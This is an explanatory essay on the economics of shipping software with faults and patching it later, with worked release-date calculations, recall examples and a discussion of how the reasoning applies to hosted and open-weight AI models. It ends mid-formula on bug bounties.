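# Shipping software before it is fixed: the economics of patching after release, and whether AI fits it

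## The choice between testing longer and fixing after release

Patching after release means selling software that still has faults and repairing them later in the copies customers already use. A *fault*, or bug, is a defect that can cause the product to fail in use. A *field failure* is a failure that happens to users after release. A *patch* is an update the seller sends out to repair a fault in existing copies. Phone apps, operating systems and many cars depend on patches. Since the early 2000s, researchers in economics and operations have studied how patches change the old business decision of when to stop testing a product and start selling it. Developers of AI models now face that decision too, and it isn't obvious that the same reasoning holds for them.

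*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) follows the standard usage, in which a person makes an error, the error leaves a fault in the code, and running the faulty code can cause a failure. Engineers distinguish faults from failures because one fault may cause thousands of failures, or none if no customer ever does what triggers it.

*The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and Bagchi, 2004) describes the trade-off from the seller's side. If testing ends too early, customers run into the faults, and the seller has to repair each one and loses some reputation and business. If testing goes on too long, the seller keeps paying testers and also incurs a *delay cost*, which is what it loses by releasing later, such as sales, learning and market position. Roy and Bagchi assume that this loss accelerates, so the tenth week of delay does more harm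 than the first.

Developers cannot wait until a product has no faults before releasing it. Programmers can clear a single module of its internal faults, but new ones appear when they join modules together, and Roy and Bagchi expect these to multiply faster and faster as modules are added. They cite a 2002 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that put the yearly cost of software faults to the US economy at $59.5 billion. Better testing could have saved an estimated $22.2 billion of that, leaving well over half of the cost in place.

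### Testing finds faults at a falling rate

Companies rarely publish their fault counts, but Wood did so for four software releases at Tandem Computers, whose customers needed their systems to be available all the time. To protect confidential figures, Wood rescaled the data so that the total number of serious faults testers found in the first release was 100. They found 75 in the first ten weeks and 25 in the next ten, including two in the last four. Part of the drop came from lighter testing in the later weeks, but the number of faults found per thousand hours of testing also fell, from about 13 to 6.

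Customers and Tandem's own staff found 34 more faults in the year after release, though a manager watching those weekly counts might have thought the product was almost free of them. The faults customers found tended to involve conditions a test laboratory could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running for months without a break.

The simplest mathematical account of this pattern rests on one assumption: the number of faults that testers find in a period is proportional to the number still there. Early on there are many to stumble over, and later there are few. In symbols,

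n(t) = N · exp(−λt)

where N is the number of faults when testing starts, t is the amount of testing so far, n(t) is the number of faults that remain, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which testers find them. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) lists the same curve, written in terms of failures seen so far, as the Goel-Okumoto model, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1979.

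The rest of this discussion uses a worked example from Roy and Bagchi. A product has 1,000 faults when testing starts, and testers find a tenth of the remaining faults each period, so λ = 0.10.

| Periods of testing done | Faults remaining | Faults found in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 10 | 368 | 35 |
| 20 | 135 | 13 |
| 30 | 50 | 5 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

The first period yields 95 faults rather than 100 because the number of remaining faults falls as the testers work. That number halves about every seven periods. If each period of testing costs the same, finding a fault in the thirty-first period costs twenty times as much as finding one in the first. The expected number remaining doesn't drop below one until period 70, and it never reaches zero.

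### What the formula leaves out

Roy and Bagchi acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that all faults are alike and that testers repair each one immediately, completely and without breaking anything else.

Software faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2016) presents a model based on a pattern that Siemens observed in its telecommunications software, where a few faults cause failures often and a great many cause them rarely. When the faults were ranked by how often they caused failures, each fault's rate was roughly 92 to 96 percent of the rate of the one above it, so the fiftieth fault's rate was only about 2 to 14 percent of the first's. Testers therefore tend to find the frequent faults early. A seller who releases soon after that will mostly leave faults that trouble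 few users, but a seller who keeps testing to find the last faults will see the search slow down even more than the formula implies. These rates don't measure how much damage each failure does.

Wood observed that repairs also introduce new faults, and that testers are less likely to catch these because they usually test repaired code less thoroughly than the original. Roy and Bagchi show how to allow for this in a simple case. If one repair in five adds a new fault, the effective rate in the running example falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and 202 faults remain after 20 periods instead of 135. The National Research Council puts this problem first among its reasons for doubting that such models can predict the reliability of software still in development.

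A "period" in the running example should mean a fixed amount of testing work, so a week in which the test machines stood idle doesn't count. When Wood measured testing in calendar weeks, the forecast of total faults for the fourth Tandem release fell from 457 to 85 within five weeks. Measured in hours of computer time, the forecast stayed between 48 and 52, and the true total turned out to be 51.

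The forecasts are not always reliable. For the first Tandem release, the simple formula predicted 33 faults after release, and 34 turned up. For the second it predicted 64, and only 8 turned up. Very few customers used that second release, which was a preliminary version, and Wood got a much closer match (33 predicted, 28 found) by treating it and its successor as one product. The forecast also depends on the formula. Wood fitted several curves to the first release, and at the end of testing their forecasts of the total number of faults ranged from 102 to 462. The actual total was 134. The simplest curve came closest, but nobody could have known that on the day of release. A more recent review, Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), found no model good enough to estimate how reliable a given piece of software is.

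The formula is still useful because it shows that each additional period of testing finds fewer faults than the one before. A seller who reads in the table that 50 faults remain should treat that figure as a guess, which could be several times too high or too low.

### What a repair costs

For a long time, repairing a fault after release cost far more than repairing it before, because software came on disks or inside devices and the seller had to get a new physical copy to everyone who had the old one. The falling yield of testing would matter less if the two costs were about the same.

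In early 1995, in the middle of tax season, more than 1.4 million copies of Intuit's tax software with calculation errors were in circulation, according to Deseret News' *Intuit admits knowing of flaws in its tax preparation software*. Intuit did not recall them. It set up a telephone line where customers could order a free corrected version, with shipping to begin on March 3, and promised to pay any tax penalties the errors caused. One customer said he had reported a problem in late December. The company had known of the faults for two or three weeks before it told customers, and an executive said it had waited to fix as many as possible at once. When every correction requires new disks and postage, it makes sense for the seller to combine corrections, even though customers keep filing incorrect returns in the meantime.

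Delivery over the internet removed most of that cost. Engineers still have to find the cause of a fault, then write and test the repair, and that work costs the same whether ten people use the product or ten million. Sending the repair to one more copy costs almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) compares this with the near-zero cost of making an extra copy of a program, and shows that patching at such a cost gives a seller a reason to release earlier, with more faults.

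The cost of a physical recall, by contrast, grows with the number of units. In July 2025 Ford recalled 694,271 sport utility vehicles in the United States because their fuel injectors might crack and leak, with a risk of fire. Insurance Journal (2025) reported an estimate that 0.3 percent of them, or about 2,100 vehicles, had the defect, but the recall had to cover them all. Ford expected to spend about $570 million. *Ford Fuel Injector Recall Will Cost $570 Million, Impact Kuga Too* (Ford Authority, 2025) notes that this sum also covers the Kuga, a sister model, so dividing it by the number of American vehicles would overstate the cost of each. Seven months later Ford (2026) announced a recall more than six times as large, of 4,380,609 vehicles, for a fault in the software that controls the connection to a trailer. The remedy was an over-the-air update. Owners could choose to have a dealer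 or mobile technician install it instead, but most of the work of a normal recall (making parts, booking workshops, fitting each vehicle) was no longer needed.

Larger vehicle recalls tend to take longer to remedy. The *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counts 3,587 vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 whose final remedy was ready within two months. These covered about 22,000 vehicles each on average, compared with about 123,000 for the 252 recalls that took longer than six months. Problems designing, making or supplying parts can delay a remedy, and a large recall needs many parts. Even once a remedy is ready, many owners never bring their vehicles in, and the average vehicle recall from 2024 reached 73.4 percent completion. Over-the-air updates provided some or all of the remedy for only about 4.4 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled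 in 2025.

Cheap patching also lets a seller keep testing after release, whereas sellers who shipped software on disks stopped testing before they released it. Testers and users then look for faults at the same time. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing And Software Release Policy For Enterprise-level Systems*, found that under this policy the best release date is earlier and the product has more undetected faults at release, but users should expect fewer field failures over its life.

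### How far a product can change after release

All of this depends on whether the seller can change the product after release, which varies a good deal between products.

*Installed software* runs on the customer's machine. The seller can offer a patch or push it out automatically, but each copy stays faulty until the patch is installed. Ford's trailer software is an example, as is most of the software on people's laptops.

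A *hosted service* runs on the seller's computers, and customers use it over a network. There is only one version to repair, so every customer gets the repair when the seller makes it. The seller can also restore an earlier version or switch the service off. However, *Patching the Cloud*, an analysis of release timing for such services, starts from the point that a seller bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software itself than when its customers do. A *hosted model* is an AI model provided in this way, so its developer can change or withdraw it.

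A seller loses control of a *published file* once someone downloads it. In AI the important case is *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone keep, run and alter a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version the next day, but nobody has to switch to it, and the first version keeps working. Intuit in 1995 had a list of registered users to write to, while a developer who has published weights may not know who has them.

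### The questions to answer

The cheapness of patches is therefore only the start of the case for releasing early. Someone who has to set a release date, or judge one that somebody else has set, needs answers to seven questions:

1. Counting only the seller's own costs, which release date is cheapest, and how far does the ability to patch move it?
2. Who pays for the field failures that an earlier release brings, and would the users have chosen the same date?
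3. Do patches reach the copies in use before the faults do their damage, and do they work?
4. If the product is a hosted AI model, can an update remove the fault at all?
5. If the product is a set of weights that no one can recall, what does the developer have to know before publishing it?
6. Could a failure do harm that stays done after the repair?
7. Can the seller begin with a small group of users, and keep the power to withdraw the product if the evidence turns bad?

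## Calculating the release date with and without patches

A seller that counts only its own costs can write them as one formula and look for the dates that minimize the total. Roy and Bagchi did this for a seller that can issue patches, building on a 2003 model by Jiang and Sarkar in which testing can continue after release and users get repairs from the company's website. Jiang and Sarkar used a numerical example to show that continued testing could cost much less than ending all testing on the release date, but they did not solve the equations. Roy and Bagchi solved them and also allowed testing to begin before development ends.

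### The seller's costs

Start the clock when development ends and testing begins. The seller releases the product at time R and stops testing at time S. Until release only the testers find faults, at the rate λ. After release users find them too, at a rate ρ (rho), so the number remaining falls faster:

n(R) = N · exp(−λR)

n(S) = n(R) · exp(−(λ+ρ)(S−R))

The total cost to the seller, leaving out the cost of development, is

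Cost = v·S + w·[ρ/(λ+ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)] + w·n(S) + g(R)

- **v·S** is the cost of testing. Each period costs v, which covers the testers' pay, their machines and the repair of whatever they find.
- **w·[ρ/(λ+ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)]** is the cost of the faults that customers find while testing is still going on. Between release and the end of testing, n(R) − n(S) faults come to light. Users find the fraction ρ/(λ+ρ) of them, and testers find the rest. Here w is the field-failure cost, counting the seller's cost alone: the repair, the patch, and the business it loses through a damaged reputation.
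- **w·n(S)** is the cost of the faults still there when testing stops, on the assumption that customers will find every one of them sooner or later.
- **g(R)** is the delay cost, which grows faster the longer the seller waits.

The formula leaves out the customer's losses from a failure, unless the seller loses business because the customer is angry. It also includes w only once for each fault, however many customers run into it.

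### When to stop testing, and when to release

One more period of testing costs v. In that period the testers find about λ·n(S) faults, each of which would otherwise have cost the seller w. (Users find some faults in the same period, but those cost w whether or not the testers are at work.) Testing pays for itself until the two amounts are equal, which gives the stopping condition:

n(S) = v/(λw)

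The stopping condition does not include the initial number of faults or the release date. If a period of testing costs 50 and a field failure costs 20, testing should stop when 25 faults are left, assuming testers find a tenth of the remaining faults each period. Since nobody can count the remaining faults, a manager can instead count the faults found each period. Under the same condition, testing should stop when that count falls below v/w, the cost of a testing period divided by the cost of a field failure, which here is 2.5.

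The release date needs a little more work. Holding the product back for one more period adds g′(R) to the delay cost, where g′ means the rate at which g is rising. In return, customers do not run into the ρ·n(R) or so faults that they would have found in that period. Those faults are still in the product, though, and users may find them later. What the seller gains is that testers will get to a fraction λ/(λ+ρ) of them first, leaving aside the few that survive until testing stops. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the release condition:

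g′(R) = w·[λρ/(λ+ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)]

Delay always costs something, so the left side is positive. The right side must therefore be positive too, which is possible only if more faults remain at release than at the end of testing. So in the cheapest plan, the seller always releases first and keeps testing afterwards.

A seller that cannot patch has to stop testing at release, since there is no way to use anything the testers find later. R and S are then the same date, the cost shrinks to v·R + w·n(R) + g(R), and the release condition becomes

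w·λ·n(R) = v + g′(R)

A seller who can't issue patches gains more from delaying release than one who can, because any fault that testers miss before release will reach a customer. Patches give a seller a second chance to catch the fault.

### A worked example

Roy and Bagchi take most of their numbers from Jiang and Sarkar. In the running example, which starts with 1,000 faults and a λ of 0.10, ρ is 0.04. A period of testing costs 50, a field failure costs 20, and the delay cost is 7R², so g′(R) is 14R. (Their printed dates are five periods later than the ones given here, because they start the clock when development begins.)

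Without patches, the release condition becomes 2·n(R) = 50 + 14R. The left side falls as R grows and the right side rises, so they are equal only at R = 18.6. With patches, the stopping condition gives n(S) = 25, and the release condition becomes 0.571·[n(R) − 25] = 14R, which holds at R = 11.7. The product has 311 faults at release, and testers and users together reduce that to 25 in another 18 periods.

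| | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 18.6 | 11.7 |
| Faults at release | 155 | 311 |
| Testing stops | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Faults when testing stops | 155 | 25 |
| Faults that customers find | 155 | 107 |
| Cost of testing | 931 | 1,484 |
| Cost of field failures | 3,107 | 2,134 |
| Cost of delay | 2,427 | 955 |
| Total cost | 6,465 | 4,573 |

The seller with patches releases a product with twice as many faults, but customers run into about a third fewer of them because testing continues after release. Of the 286 faults found between release and the end of testing, testers find 204 and customers find 82. Customers also find the 25 that remain when testing ends. Without patches, testing stops at period 18.6, and customers find all the remaining faults.

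The patched product also has fewer faults on any date when both would be on sale. By period 18.6, when the unpatched product would be released, the patched one is down to 118 faults, compared with 155 in the unpatched one. Early users do worse, because customers find about 55 of the 107 faults during the seven periods when the unpatched product would still be in the laboratory.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled software that a supplier builds to order for a large organisation. Continued testing also lowered the total expected cost and improved reliability throughout the product's life, and uncertainty about the market didn't change this. Counterintuitively, they found that a supplier should release even earlier if it will have fewer testers after release.

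The plan with patches saves money only if the seller keeps its testers working after release. Suppose the seller releases at period 11.7, the release date in the plan with patches, and then moves the testers to another project. Customers eventually find all 311 faults, and the formula gives a total cost of about 7,760. That is 20 percent more than the seller would have paid by testing until period 18.6 and never patching. Releasing early without the later testing is therefore the most expensive of these plans, but the company's accounts will take a while to show it because the savings come before the cost of the faults.

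### What moves the date

Roy and Bagchi repeat the calculation with a lower and a higher field-failure cost.

| Cost of a field failure (w) | Release without patches | Total cost | Release with patches | Testing stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16.7 | 5,611 | 10.1 | 27.2 | 3,991 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 6,465 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 4,573 |
| 25 | 20.2 | 7,183 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 5,070 |

(The printed total for w = 15 with patches is 3,911, but the paper's formula gives 3,991, so one digit is probably a misprint.) When failures cost more, the seller should test longer and release later. Across this range of failure costs, patches bring release forward by about seven periods and cut the total cost by about 29 percent. The range is narrow, however, and these results may not hold if a field failure costs ten times as much.

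The size of w also matters less than the difference between w and the cost of repairing the same fault during testing. When Roy and Bagchi add a cost for each repair made during testing, it is subtracted from w in both conditions. So if a field failure costs 20 and a repair during testing costs 5, the best release dates are those in the row for 15. A seller that enters the full cost of a field failure, ignoring what it would have paid to repair the fault during testing, will test for too long.

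In the model in *Patching the Cloud*, a seller that hosts its own software makes more profit than one whose customers run the software themselves. It does best by releasing earlier, with more faults, and repairing a smaller proportion of them. The table might suggest that it would release later, because it bears more of the cost of defects, but a higher field-failure cost is a reason to delay only if the rest of the business stays the same. The seller in this model also chooses what proportion of faults to repair, whereas Roy and Bagchi's seller repairs every fault it learns about.

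The value of ρ has a larger effect than anything in the table. Roy and Bagchi expect it to be lower than λ because users are less efficient than testers at finding faults. That is reasonable for business software with a few dozen customers, but much less so for a phone app with millions of users, who together may try more things in an afternoon than the testers did in a month. Higher values of ρ in the same equations give the following results.

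| Rate at which users find faults (ρ) | Release with patches | Faults that customers find | Total cost | Saving from patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.7 | 107 | 4,573 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 14.7 | 128 | 5,352 | 17% |
| 0.40 | 17.3 | 146 | 6,092 | 6% |

As ρ rises further, the release date moves towards 18.6, the date for a seller with no patches. Patches make early release cheaper in this model because testers can find a fault after release and repair it before a customer meets it. If customers nearly always find the faults first, the seller gains very little from patching.

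Starting to test sooner also helps a little. If testers begin halfway through development, as soon as enough modules are ready, release with patches comes about one period earlier and the total cost falls from 4,573 to 4,318.

### Repairs take time

The formula assumes that a patch costs nothing and is available as soon as someone finds the fault. *Optimal software release time incorporating fault correction* (Gokhale, 2003) points out that models that assume instant repair predict cost and release time too optimistically.

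Faults that escape testing also tend to take longer to resolve. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 faults found after release with an equal number that developers of the same open-source projects had caught before release. The median time from opening a report to closing it was 14 days for faults caught before release. For those found afterward, it was 25 days in C or C++ programs and 28 days in Java programs. The number of people involved was nearly the same, so Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the extra time to technical difficulty. Some of it may be waiting time, since a report can stay open while nobody is working on it.

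A few repairs take far longer than that. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) scored 5,043 faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by how hard they were to repair. Two-thirds were easy. The hardest 1 percent took a median of 249.5 days, but that figure is high partly because repair time also counted toward the score.

We can estimate how long repairs can take to reach users before the argument for early release fails. In the worked example, users have about a 4 percent chance per period of running into any given fault. If a repair takes four periods to reach users, about 15 percent of the faults that testers find after release will hit a customer before the repair arrives. That adds some 30 field failures and raises the total from 107 to 137, which is still below 155. If a period is a week, four periods is close to the medians that Cotroneo and colleagues found.

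At seven periods, customers meet about as many faults as they would have without patches. The seller's total cost is still well below what it would have been, at about 5,570 against 6,465, because it keeps everything it saved by releasing early. This calculation is favorable to patches, since it assumes that customers install the repair on every copy once it arrives.

If each patch costs money to prepare and send, the seller also has a reason to save up repairs and send them together, as Intuit did with its disks. Later models therefore treat the patch date as a separate decision. Kapur, Singh and Shrivastava (2018), in *A unified approach for optimal release, patching and testing time*, say it isn't economical for a firm to keep testing just to keep supplying patches, and they look for separate dates for release, patching and the end of testing. Saxena, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling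 Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, add a 26-week warranty. Using an old data set in which testers found 328 faults in 19 weeks, they put release at 20.9 weeks and the first patch at 23.1 weeks.

These additions do not change the basic answer, which is that the seller releases the product with faults and repairs them later. The detailed results of Saxena and colleagues deserve some caution, though, because they report that 127 faults are found and removed in the roughly two weeks between release and the patch, while their own formula and parameters give about three.

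### Faults differ, and one fault can fail many times

The total includes w once per fault, so a fault that one customer notices costs the seller as much as one that stops ten thousand people from logging in. This may be close enough for software built for a single large client, but it is badly wrong for a mass-market product. If five customers a day run into a fault that takes 25 days to repair, it produces 125 failures, and the seller should account for all of them when setting w.

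Correcting this raises w, which means a later release, as the table of field-failure costs showed. It also makes patches more valuable, because a fault that nobody can patch keeps causing failures for as long as people use the product. The formula leaves out that difference because it uses the same w per fault for both sellers.

There is also an error in the other direction. The term w·n(S) includes the full cost of every fault left at the end of testing, but Roy and Bagchi acknowledge that customers may never find some of them. The many rarely triggered faults in the Siemens software described earlier would be examples.

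Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, argue that a count of faults is the wrong thing to estimate. Ten faults behind an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Their paper proposes that sellers use a trial with real users to estimate the probability that the next fault encountered will be one nobody has seen. If trial users run into faults n times, and s faults turn up exactly once, the estimate is s/n. For example, if 400 encounters include eight faults that turned up only once, the estimate is 2 percent. The reasoning is that when many faults have shown up only once, there are probably others that have not shown up yet.

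The method needs no assumption about how many faults there are or how often each one occurs, which is an advantage over the curves Wood fitted. But it does need data on how many users each fault affected, which an ordinary list of bug reports, with one entry per fault, doesn't provide.

The estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29 percent and the true figure 28 percent, but the estimate was too low in nearly half the runs. Every observation in these simulations is an encounter with some fault, so the estimate is a share of encounters with faults. To turn it into a share of users, a seller would have to know how often users meet any fault. The estimate also leaves out how much harm each failure does.

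### Repairs can add faults

*RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) examined 97,347 changes made to the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 12.2 percent introduced at least one new fault. In one case, developers corrected the address used to open the saved passwords page, and the page then began to open inside a pop-up window. The true share is probably higher, since some faults are never found and developers do not always trace a fault to the change that caused it. The figure covers every kind of change, including new features, so it isn't a failure rate for repairs.

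*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) covers only patches for security faults in open-source software. Of 25,113 such faults in a US government database, 1,646 had more than one patch. Often the reason was harmless, such as several versions of the same program needing repair. But in 641 cases an earlier patch had not fully removed the fault, and in 119 a patch had introduced a new one.

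One of the incomplete repairs was in the Linux kernel. A programmer added a check to reject numbers that were too large, but didn't notice that the program could read a very large number as negative and let it through. The complete repair came 18 days later. Together these cases make up about 3 percent of the faults in the database. This is a minimum, because it includes only the failures that someone noticed and recorded.

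Neither study gives the exact number used in the formula, but even the higher figure makes little difference to the release date. If 12.2 percent of repairs add a fault, the effective λ falls from 0.10 to about 0.088, and the best release date with patches moves by little more than half a period. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that a fault introduced by a patch may be much worse than an average one, since the patch can bring it to every customer at about the same time.

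### Nobody knows the numbers in advance

To calculate a release date, a seller has to estimate λ, ρ, w and the delay cost, usually from very little data. In *Risk-based software release policy under parameter uncertainty* (2011), a seller that wants to reach a certain level of reliability by release has only a 50 percent chance of doing so if it chooses the average of the possible release dates. *A risk-reduction approach for optimal software release time determination* proposes releasing later than the average, which increases testing costs.

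Better tools can also overturn an estimate that has looked sound for years. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports how many security faults Firefox's developers fixed each month. The number stayed between 20 and 30 through 2025 and was 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. In April, after the developers had begun searching the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models, it was 423. Two of the faults they found with AI had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. An estimate of the remaining faults based on the 2025 counts would have been far too low.

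So λ depends on the testers and their tools as much as on the product. If the testers in the worked example had found faults twice as fast from the start, the best release date with patches would move from 11.7 to 8.4, and the product would have 188 faults at release instead of 311. Firefox had already been in use for many years when the new tools came, and they mainly revealed how many faults earlier testing had missed.

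Patches make this kind of mistake less expensive. Suppose a seller believes a product has 1,000 faults and releases it on the best date for that number, but the product has 2,000. Without patches, the total cost is 9,572, about 717 more than if the seller had known the true number. With patches, the cost is 6,598, about 349 more than the best possible. The seller achieves this result only if it notices that testers are still finding more than 2.5 faults a period at the planned end of testing, and keeps them working for another five periods.

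## Working out who gains and who pays when software ships with faults

The release formula counts only the seller's costs. Users lose time, money or data when a product fails, but they also gain from having it sooner. Failures can also hurt people who never bought the product. If criminals use a security fault to take over thousands of home computers and flood a hospital's website with traffic, the fault harms a hospital that didn't choose the software. When these gains and losses are included, the cheapest release date for the seller may be too early or too late. One of the best-known results in this field is that a monopolist releases too late.

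### One patch serves every buyer

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues study how early a seller releases a product with faults and how much it invests in repairing it afterwards. The cost of producing a patch is spread over all the buyers. If it costs $200,000 to find a fault, repair it and test the repair, that is $200 per customer for a product with 1,000 customers and ten cents for one with two million. The seller of the smaller product may well leave the fault alone, while the seller of the larger one has a strong reason to repair it.

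Testing before release is also a one-time cost that benefits every buyer, but it delays sales to all of them. A week's delay costs the seller more in a larger market, and patching lets the seller fix faults without delaying the release. Arora and colleagues find that sellers in larger markets have more reason to release early with more faults and patch later.

Arora and colleagues compare software with physical goods, whose makers pay for repairs one unit at a time. In their comparison, market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. A software monopolist with similar costs releases a product with more faults than the maker of a physical good would, and then spends more on support. In a 2003 version of the paper, they add that patching and early release reinforce each other, because a seller that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner.

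### Why a monopolist may release too late

Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer faults than would be best for society.

Such a result can arise because a seller keeps only part of the benefit of its product. Suppose a shop owner would pay up to $100 a month for accounting software that costs $60 a month. Each month of delay costs the seller $60 in revenue and the shop owner $40 in benefit. The seller has no reason to count the shop owner's $40, so it tests for too long. However, it may also undercount the cost of failures because it doesn't pay for all the damage, which leads it to release too soon.

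The worked example can show how these two errors compare. The costs to buyers and outsiders in the table are invented for illustration.

| Whose costs count | Delay cost | Field-failure cost | Best release date, with patches | Faults at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's only | 7R² | 20 | 11.7 | 311 |
| Also what buyers lose by waiting | 14R² | 20 | 8.3 | 434 |
| Also 20 per fault that buyers lose through failures | 14R² | 40 | 11.9 | 304 |
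| Also 60 per fault that outsiders lose | 14R² | 100 | 17.4 | 176 |

If buyers lose only by waiting, the seller's date of 11.7 is more than three periods too late. If each fault also costs buyers 20, the two errors nearly cancel, and the seller's date is almost right. If outsiders lose another 60 per fault, the seller releases nearly six periods too early. Arora and colleagues use a different model, so the table doesn't test their result, but it shows that the result could easily reverse when failures are expensive for people other than the seller.

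### Whether buyers can pay less for a faulty product

Some of the buyers' losses come back to the seller, because people who expect a product to fail won't pay as much for it. Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, works this out for security faults in software that a monopolist sells to firms. A firm's gain from buying is

θ·(V − L(q)) − p

where p is the price, V is what the software would be worth if it were perfectly secure, and L(q) is the expected loss from attacks on software of security quality q. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 there are no losses. The last symbol, θ (theta), measures how much the firm depends on the software. A bank has a high θ because it gets a lot out of the software and would lose a lot in an attack.

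A monopolist that wants to sell to every firm can charge no more than the least dependent firm will pay, θ_min·(V − L(q)). If it improves the software enough to reduce L by a dollar, it can raise the price by θ_min dollars. So it has a reason to reduce its customers' losses even though none of them can sue it.

That reason is too weak, though, because the average firm loses more than the least dependent one. If θ is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, taking a dollar off L is worth $2 to the average customer but brings the seller only $1.50 from each. Kim therefore finds that the monopolist provides less security than would be best for society. This is compatible with the finding of Arora and colleagues that a monopolist ships too few faults, because Kim's model has no release date, and its seller improves security by spending money, without making customers wait.

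Prices can push a seller to make better software only if buyers can judge what they are buying. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series of articles on software liability, argues that a country shouldn't rely on users to create demand for better code, because the average user's security habits are so poor. Buyers can also care more about new features than about faults. In the model in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013), a product with three times the functions and three times the faults still attracts more users if faults deter buyers only mildly.

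Outsiders can't pay less for faulty software, because they don't pay for it at all. The hospital in the opening example is not a customer of the software company, so it can't threaten to leave. Unless the law or bad publicity makes the seller pay, none of the hospital's loss enters w, the seller's field-failure cost. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier (2007) argues that information security is more an economic problem than a technical one, and that liability would solve it by making the people best placed to fix it responsible for it.

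### Competition brings release forward

Arora and colleagues' 2003 paper also covers a market with two sellers. The seller whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but customers can use it sooner, and the seller invests more in patches. Early faults are therefore a poor guide to which company serves its customers better.

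The monopolist in their model releases too late, so competition helps by bringing the release forward. Competition would do harm in the last row of the table, where the monopolist already releases too early, because an earlier release hurts outsiders whichever company releases first.

Competition may also affect how sellers behave after release. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied security faults shared by several companies' products. Other companies affected by the same fault influenced how long a seller took to issue its patch, whether they were direct rivals or sold in different markets. These data measure how quickly sellers issued patches, so they can't confirm the prediction about release dates.

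### When the seller runs the software

In *Patching the Cloud*, the seller of hosted software releases earlier and repairs a smaller proportion of its defects than the seller of installed software. After patching, the hosted product has more defects than the installed one, but it may still have *fewer* than would be socially efficient. Repairs take engineers away from other work, and some faults do too little harm to justify that. A long list of unrepaired faults in a hosted service therefore doesn't show that the seller is saving money at users' expense. That conclusion would be safer if the faults were known to cause serious losses, especially for people who have no contract with the seller.

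### Users as testers

Users of a faulty product also do some of the seller's testing. Many programs send a report to the seller when they crash. According to August and Niculescu, Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million of these reports a day in 2010. Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that such reports had let the company address, in a single update, 29 percent of the errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it.

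In August and Niculescu's model, the seller stops testing at release and relies on users to find faults. The chance that someone finds a given fault depends on how many people use the product, what share of them send reports, and how much each user's reports contribute. This chance therefore grows as the product sells, whereas Roy and Bagchi kept ρ, the rate at which users find faults, constant. The seller also continuously loses goodwill in proportion to the number of users and the number of remaining faults, while the basic formula leaves out the number of users.

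August and Niculescu find that when more users agree to send reports, a seller should release earlier if lost goodwill costs a lot compared with processing a report and the seller makes repairs quickly. Under those conditions, the seller has a lot to gain from finding faults sooner.

But if losing goodwill costs the seller little, reports cost a lot to process, and users as a group find faults slowly compared with testers, more reporting can be a reason to release later. The seller then does better to find more of the faults itself first. Users' reports are often harder to interpret than testers' and may describe a fault the seller already knows about. One study that August and Niculescu cite found that recognizing a duplicate can take more than 20 minutes. The effect on the release date is small in their numerical examples. As the share of users who send reports goes from none to all, the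 best release date stays between about 0.94 and 0.99 on a product life of 1.5.

In this model, a product with a short life should go on sale as soon as people are willing to adopt it, because there is little time to earn money from it. A company with disciplined development methods can also release its software as soon as it has a complete version, because that version has fewer faults to begin with. August and Niculescu quote 7.5 faults per thousand lines of code for companies at the lowest of five standard levels of discipline and 1.05 for those at the highest. If two companies release equally early, one may expose its users to seven times as many faults as the other.

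The seller can recruit volunteers to try the product before release, known as beta testing, which supplies fault reports without much loss of goodwill. August and Niculescu find that a disciplined company that can process reports cheaply tends to respond to a larger group of volunteers by releasing later, because it gets more out of each extra week of testing, while a company with expensive report processing tends to release earlier.

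All these calculations include users' losses only as goodwill the seller loses. In the model, even that loss ends when the seller stops supporting the product, although customers may keep using it with its remaining faults.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a security fault and reports it privately to the seller. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model it as a race. If a severe fault is still in the product at release, n expert ethical hackers and m criminals look for it, and only the first to find it gets anything. An ethical hacker earns the bounty and some recognition. A criminal earns whatever the fault is worth, for example through ransom payments. A larger bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they are more likely to get there first. The most profitable bounty for a severe fault is

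p = ½·[T + (c_w/c_b)·W − r] − ½·[(m+n)(m+n−1)/m]·(c_w/K)

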